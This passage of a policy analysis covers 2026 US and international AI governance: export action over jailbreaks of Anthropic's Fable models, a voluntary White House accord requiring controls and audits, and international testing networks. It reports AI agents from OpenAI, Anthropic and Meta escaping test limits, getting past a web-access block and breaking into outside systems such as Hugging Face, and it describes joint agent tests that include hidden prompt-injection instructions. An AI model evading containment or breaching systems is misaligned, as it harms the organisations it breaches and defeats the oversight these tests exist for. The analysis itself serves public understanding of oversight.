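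The White House kept resisting disclosure in the autumn. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. But the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The US institute also published little about American models, so the public could not see the testing rules or the results.

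### Dangers other than hacking

Security powers proved strong enough to stop a product, which is one job of a safety regulator. Lutnick's letter took two frontier models off the market in an evening. Whether these powers can also prevent other kinds of harm depends on which dangers officials look for.

The 2026 measures add little to the existing voluntary tests for biological and chemical weapons. The reported framework refers to national security risks in general, which could include these weapons, but the executive order requires a benchmark only for hacking. Anthropic adopted Fable's restrictions on biology voluntarily.

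These powers only partly address the risk of losing control of a model. The NSA's threshold may cover many of the models that would be hardest to contain, but it doesn't test whether a model would attack anything without instructions. NSPM-11 comes closer to addressing that risk, but only for the government's own systems.

None of these measures deals with unfair treatment, job losses or other social harms. NSPM-11 forbids ideological bias in the AI that national security agencies use, but it doesn't mention discrimination.

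The export power could in principle cover much more than hacking. Lutnick also cited a law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a future commerce secretary might use it against a model that helped design a virus or kept escaping from tests. But a developer can't prepare for a standard that appears only in a private letter after release. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it still lost the product three days after launch because nobody had agreed how serious a weakness had to be before the government would act.

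Anthropic has proposed making that judgement by scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A weakness that let users do only what weaker models already allowed would score low on the first criterion. This would favour Anthropic, which believes the June finding was that kind of weakness. But the scheme gives developers and officials specific criteria to argue about, which the export letter did not. Anthropic also accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

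Congress could start from the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which could give the government's reviews the public legal basis they lack. In July the Congressional Research Service described it as a discussion draft that would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, as well as security testing of frontier models. If the bill defines "security testing" as narrowly as Trump did in June, however, the tests would still miss a model that was dangerous for reasons other than its hacking ability. Another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

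## How Washington responded when AI agents themselves caused breaches

From July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission during tests. No criminal or hostile state had directed the agents, so the breaches did not fit easily into a policy designed for human adversaries. In September, several company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump refused, and on 29 September he and six companies signed a voluntary accord that left the companies to police themselves.

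### What the companies disclosed

In July OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI later described how its agents had coordinated during the incident, and that more hacks by agents were emerging by early August.

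By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these alongside testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI also made a disclosure about government websites in September, in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

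All this comes from the companies' own accounts. Trump had ended the federal reporting requirement for frontier developers in January 2025, so officials depended largely on what the companies chose to tell them.

An organisation breached by an AI agent has to find the intruder, repair the flaw and work out what the intruder touched, much as it would after any other breach. The cyber defences that Trump ordered in June would therefore help against a stray agent as well as a criminal. But measures aimed at outsiders do little when the developer itself is running the agent, and a review shortly before release comes too late if the breach happens during earlier testing.

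### The calls for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to stop competing for technical supremacy. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He wanted the companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together while they worked on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

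The best argument for a joint slowdown is that a company gains little safety by stopping alone. It loses customers and researchers while its rivals keep building the same kind of system. If all the companies slow down together, they keep their relative positions and gain time to fix controls that had just failed. Amodei therefore said that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. He asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

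The case for slowing down doesn't depend on the exact date in his forecast, which could easily be wrong. Defining and enforcing a slowdown are harder problems. For example, a company could stop releasing models but keep training them, and its rivals would struggle to find out.

### Why Trump refused

Trump's main reason was China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters during a trip to Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. He also denied the danger, calling it "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang at a conference on 14 September and saying that robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

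David Sacks, his adviser on AI, argued that a company that found its unreleased models frightening enough could slow down without anyone's permission. He said companies already had a selfish reason to be careful, because one whose product enabled a seriously damaging cyber-attack would face enormous liability claims. He suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Together, these points make a serious case against a slowdown. A slowdown that covered only democracies would help China catch up. Based on the US institute's July estimate, a six-month pause could erase the entire American lead. A slowdown that included China would need a way to check compliance, which nobody had yet built. Until someone does, supporters of this view say, each company should judge its own models and bear the consequences of its mistakes.

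Sacks was right that Anthropic could stop whenever it liked, but that doesn't answer Amodei's point that stopping alone would achieve little. Liability also has limits as a safeguard, because it works only if the victims can prove who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Those conditions are least likely to be met in the worst accidents.

Trump and Sacks also gave conflicting accounts of the companies' motives. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them "if strongly implemented". Sacks thought the companies stood to gain from regulation. Both can be true only if the companies expected weak rules, and neither man offered evidence that they did.

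The president's position was not popular. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that development speed up without government ground rules.

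### "Super intelligence"

Trump had meanwhile decided to rename AI, arguing at the UN General Assembly in September that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use that term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

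The order renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, but kept the existing definition in American law, which includes fairly simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

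Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean a system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, warned readers that the accord's title referred to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The confusion could matter in Congress, where one proposal would ban superintelligent AI. A carelessly drafted ban that followed the government's new usage could also cover simple AI systems, such as spam filters.

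### The accord's four commitments

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day, after a lunch with technology executives. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

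1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The company gives this team the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
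3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would take the steps whether or not the law required it.

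The promise about unintended hacking is a direct response to the summer's breaches, and a company can break that promise even if nobody attacked or misused its model. The first commitment also fills a gap in Executive Order 14409, because the controls apply during training, so they could catch a dangerous agent that the company uses only internally.

But the signatories set no measure of success. They did not say how often a control may fail, how serious an incident must be before a company stops a test, or what happens if a company ignores its auditor. They did not promise to publish the audits or show them to the government. They also did not promise to slow down, although Anthropic had proposed doing so and the leaders of three of the companies had backed the idea less than three weeks earlier.

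Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks celebrated that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### Can companies police themselves?

The accord closely resembles how American companies check their accounts. A listed company has internal controls over its finances, staff who test them, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Scott Kupor, an official now working on AI policy, uses a version of this comparison. According to Curi, he and his colleagues believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law severe enough to rival ordinary government oversight.

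If an auditor tells the board that the company's test environments are leaking, the directors can no longer claim ignorance. If they do nothing and the company assures investors that its models are under control, shareholders could sue when the next breach drives down the share price. Directors who fear such a lawsuit would demand repairs even without a new AI law.

This is a real incentive that could address one of the most worrying problems reported at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to dismiss if a team and an auditor could each report directly to the board.

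However, securities law protects investors, and the people an agent harms may not own shares. A breach that ruins a small charity might not affect the developer's share price. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by warning investors in advance. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general warning like that doesn't excuse hiding a specific fault, but it makes it harder for investors to say they didn't know the technology was dangerous.

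Financial audits also depend on more than companies' good intentions. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public body to set standards for auditors and inspect their work. Accountants had shared rules for measuring profit long before then, but there are no comparable rules for measuring whether an AI agent is under control. Under the accord, an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are poor.

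Some private standards exist. Deutscher noted that a start-up called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, written with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. But private auditors may still lack what they need to judge some dangers. OpenAI itself argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction.

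Deutscher also pointed out that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Before the breaches, leading developers already had controls meant to stop models from launching cyber-attacks. The accord mainly adds a second and third set of people to check those controls, and their checks are useful only if they can make the company act on what they find.

### The promises of 2023

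President Biden had also announced voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 his administration secured eight promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. All but one of the accord's six signatories, Musk's company, had made similar promises three years earlier.

| | Voluntary commitments, 2023 | White House AI accord, 2026 |
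|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons; hacking; self-copying; bias and other social harms | Hacking, biological and chemical threats; unintended access to outside systems |
| Outside checks | Tests of models before release | Audits of the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | Independent committee to oversee the work |
| Information | Share risks with governments and other companies; publish reports on major new models | Companies meet to update standards; no promise to publish |
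| Other promises | Protect model weights; mark AI-generated content; research social harms | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects than the promises companies made in 2023, but it is more precise about who inside a company is responsible. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models, but their board members were not required to read the results. The 2026 accord also deals more directly with agents that exceed their instructions. It omits bias, privacy and the marking of synthetic content, in line with most American policy since 2025.

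The accord contains no promise to publish, which is a bigger step backwards. In 2023 outsiders could at least compare a company's public report with its model's behaviour, but now they may never learn what the auditor found.

The companies meant their 2023 promises to last until regulations covering much the same ground took effect, and Biden followed them three months later with a compulsory reporting duty. Trump instead offered his accord as an alternative to regulation. In *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, Basu (2026) called this one of several bets that tie the president's fortunes to the industry's, with the danger that Washington steps in only after the damage is done. A Quinnipiac poll he cites found that 74% of Americans do not trust AI executives.

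### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to bring together the government's scattered work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge fits the view of AI as a security issue. But Clayton also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, so he is well suited to a policy that relies on boards and auditors.

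The members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that slower development or new rules would weaken competition. The two sides disagree about how far to trust American companies, a somewhat different division from the one over chips, which was about how to treat China.

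Kupor said there was "no daylight" between Trump and his officials on the need to win. Their instructions are to avoid holding up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe way forward. He argued against detailed legislation because a law based on current knowledge of a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date and have unintended effects. That is a good reason to keep today's test questions out of a statute but not to forgo legislation entirely, since Congress could require companies to report breaches or submit to audits and leave the technical details to an agency that can revise them.

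The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work. If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting the members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
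- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and harmful uses;
- model control and accountability.

The third subject is the closest the White House has come to putting loss of control on its agenda for frontier models in general. Trump's June memorandum on controllable AI applied only to systems that national security agencies use. The advisers could still interpret "control" narrowly, for example as control over who can access a model, and their report will create no duties by itself.

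### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when Clayton's task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates. The table is based on the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team; appoint an outside auditor; announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
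| By the end of January 2027 | Bring in basic internal standards for those controls; try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The promise about the board is the weakest, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The planned controls are again meant to stop models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", so the lesson of the summer was still on the agenda.

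The dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask Meta or Google to name its auditor. Judging the quality of the audits will be much harder, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing and the companies write their own minimum standards. An auditor hired in December may have no agreed standard until the end of January. The board committee could then meet on the last day of January and review compliance before any audit has taken place.

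The task force's deadline creates a similar problem. If its members make their recommendations in mid-February, they will probably know whether the companies have set up the four layers, but not whether those layers prevent breaches.

### Did the hazard frame return to the White House?

The breaches may have forced the administration to accept that AI systems are themselves a hazard, or officials may have acknowledged that concern only as something for companies to manage.

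The official texts give the first reading some support. In 2025 Howard Lutnick didn't mention loss of control when he listed the US institute's priorities. By the end of 2026 the president had signed a document about models that enter systems in unintended ways, his task force had ordered a report on controlling models, and NIST had helped write guidance on agents that act without instructions. All three cover American models, even when no adversary is involved.

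Trump's own words suggest otherwise. He had called the danger a hoax two weeks before signing the accord, and on the day of the signing he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also had political reasons to want an announcement in late September, five weeks before the midterm elections. In 2025, Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't prove that the donation influenced the accord, but it is a good reason to want an independent check on companies that had just promised to supervise themselves.

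Washington responded much more harshly to the possibility of misuse by outsiders than to actual breaches by the models themselves. In June, officials learned that people might get round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and within days a legal order had taken two models off the market worldwide. Over the following months, agents from three companies entered real systems without permission, and the companies received an invitation to lunch and a document with no penalties.

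The law explains part of the difference. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a product, so they do little when an American company's agent escapes from an American test. Officials had no AI safety statute to use instead. That was at least partly their choice, since they had not asked Congress for one and in March had asked it not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

The second reading is therefore right about authority, because no official gained the power to inspect a company's controls, see an audit or stop a test. Its claim that self-policing was the only response is slightly too strong, since the government is itself studying model control and already runs voluntary reviews. Officials were again willing to discuss AI as a hazard, including in writing, but the government did not go back to treating that hazard as its responsibility.

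### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November and take control in January 2027. In September, congressional leaders had agreed that they should do something about AI but had no firm plan. The ideas under discussion ranged from rules on biological and nuclear risks to the ban on superintelligent systems.

The accord gives the new majority an obvious starting point, because six companies have already accepted that its steps might become law. A bill could require every frontier developer to follow them, including those that did not sign. It could also add a common standard for auditors, reports to a federal agency and a duty to disclose breaches, all of which the accord lacks. The companies could hardly object to the basic structure, but they might well object to showing the government the results.

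Another possible starting point is the draft Great American AI Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's proposals, describes it as bipartisan. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass, and they would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each house required to override him. A bargain is possible, since he wants Congress to override state AI laws and Democrats could demand federal safety duties in return. They could also attach measures to a spending or defence bill that he would be reluctant to veto.

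Some of the most useful steps don't need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call the companies' executives to testify, and can subpoena the auditors' reports, the records of the summer's breaches and the unpublished testing framework. The companies' first auditors are due to be in place by then. The White House may fight in court to withhold its own papers, but the companies would find it harder to refuse.

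## What became of the international safety summits and network

An AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Nairobi or Shanghai as easily as it can break into a computer in Texas. At Bletchley in 2023, governments including those of the US and China agreed that the danger came from the technology itself, so it made sense to study it together. By 2026 Trump was describing AI as a race that one country would win, and people disagreed about whether governments that see AI this way can still manage a shared danger.

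A hopeful view is that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other when both would otherwise lose. If an American company's agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company, the Chinese government could easily mistake the accident for an attack by the US government, and both sides would benefit from a phone call to clear it up. They could also agree on how to test a model without either side giving up its lead.

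On a pessimistic view, the most useful measures, such as limits on training or delays before release, slow development. A government that believes it is in a race won't slow down unless it can check that its rival is doing the same. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

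### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, which was the first chair. MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety* lists the meeting's subjects as the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. In their mission statement, the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

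China was not a member of the network, so the United States and China could not have used it to settle their differences. It was a test only of whether friendly governments would keep cooperating after some of them stopped talking about safety.

The international safety network continued under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which its members announced in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the network's mission was to build trust in AI, and the announcement linked that trust to jobs and adoption.

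The network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since it reflected the focus on measurement that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, preferred. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network in November 2024, although the institute didn't get that name until more than six months later.

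The change also narrowed the network's purpose. At its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, summarises it. It covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened. This is useful because two governments can't compare a model's dangers if they measure them differently. But none of these topics concerns how dangerous a model would have to be before somebody should hold it back. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had planned to identify such thresholds.

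### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) dated them to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and found no later ones. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot. The second covered several languages and cybersecurity. The United States did not take part in the third, which began the month after Lutnick renamed the American institute.

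The third exercise was about AI agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how it worked. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 158 tasks in English, most of them adapted from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight other languages. The tasks were of three kinds:

- **A malicious user:** someone asks the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
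- **A hidden instruction:** the user asks for something harmless, but a file or website tells the agent to send private data to a stranger. The agent should ignore it.
- **A careless request:** nobody means any harm. For example, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask.

The third kind is what someone who holds the hazard frame would want to see, because the harm has no attacker behind it.

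The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average across languages, and the smaller one in about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, the best scores had reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. An agent could also fail without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or using its tools wrongly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

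The testers also used two other models to judge the agents. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. This is a risk for any government that hopes to automate its testing.

Britain led the other half, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models the same hacking puzzles many times, changing one setting at a time to learn how much a score depends on the testers' choices. These settings included the tools available and how much text a model could process before it had to stop. If one institute reports that a model is dangerous and another reports that it is harmless, this kind of work could show that they disagreed because they used different settings.

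#### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues examined who controlled the exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records don't show it running a model in any of the three. Canada had no documented role in running models either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

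This matters for a danger that crosses borders. If agents are worse at recognising fraud in Kiswahili, Kenyans will suffer first, but their institute may need help to check a new model. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their limited roles.

### The American and British institutes

In their September 2025 technology agreement, the US and UK governments committed their two institutes, which founded the field, to keep working together. That work is the part of the old cooperation most likely to have survived intact.

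American methods continued to shape the network's work even when American officials did not join a test. The United States was absent from the third joint test, but Seah and colleagues used the US institute's version of one of the two sets of hacking puzzles. AISI says the network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document about evaluation.

There is less public evidence of joint testing. The last published network exercise that included both institutes was in February 2025, the month Britain changed its institute's name. They may have tested models together since then without announcing it, because both keep much of their work on weapons secret.

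The partnership is also unequal. The June export order and the interruption to British testing in the autumn showed that the British institute needs the US government's permission for an essential part of its work, while the American institute needs no similar permission from the British government.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the Bletchley series and the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Delegates from more than 100 countries attended, as did more than 20 heads of state, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the conference and exhibition.

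The hosts wanted to move the discussion to "demonstrable impact" and more widely shared growth. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the declaration's seven pillars, which include training people, widening access to AI, using it in science, and making systems trustworthy and energy-efficient. The signatories called secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for public trust and for economic and social benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that they pointed to several voluntary schemes but made no concrete commitments.

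This time the United States and Britain both signed, as did China. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and international organisations, about three times the number at Bletchley.

It is hard to tell from the text why the United States and Britain signed it. It covers much of the same ground as the Paris declaration, which both had refused to sign. It also contains no concrete commitments, so Britain's complaint that the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity applies equally here.

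The United States most likely signed because doing so had no downside and refusing would have offended India, a large market where it wants to sell its AI. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that Britain followed the American lead in Paris, though it could easily have had its own reasons to please India.

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argued during the week of the New Delhi summit that such a huge event was unlikely to make much progress on international governance and that smaller or regional meetings had better prospects. The summit's declaration supports this prediction, since it required so little that almost everyone could agree to it.

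### The G7 at Evian and the Security Council

A smaller meeting came closer to the hard questions when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days before the meeting began, the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, which showed US allies how quickly they could lose access.

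G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto noted that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a session on access and on threats such as cyberterrorism.

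The scheme would treat AI like advanced weapons, which countries share with allies and keep from enemies. An Italian bank with early access to a powerful model could repair its systems before criminals attacked them. But access doesn't make the model easier to control, and sharing only with allies leaves out China, the other country that builds many frontier models.

The UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, discussed the risks of AI on 23 September, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

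### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Despite their rivalry, the US and China discussed AI with each other in 2026. It came up when Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University in Shanghai saw that meeting as a step towards a more practical dialogue. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had held talks on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

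Xi then visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". In its account of the talks, China referred to jointly preventing misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. Xi also raised loss of control, saying that AI must always stay under human control.

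Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much of the American work on the channel. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. At the time, the White House was still refusing to publish its own framework for such tests.

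Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to verify the agreement, and he did not mention a formal session of the new dialogue, which the White House had promised by November.

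On the same visit, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States had tightened its controls on chips three days earlier. Bessent, who favoured those controls, saw no contradiction, saying an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In his view, the human role in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

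Bessent's record is the best evidence for the hopeful answer, because he pursued competition and cooperation at the same time. But everything he negotiated also fits the pessimists' prediction, because a warning channel, a conversation about test methods and a promise about military decisions would not delay any company's next model. Neither government offered to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

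EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The US government also still relies on developers to report breaches voluntarily. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese network, US officials could warn Beijing only if the developer had chosen to tell them.
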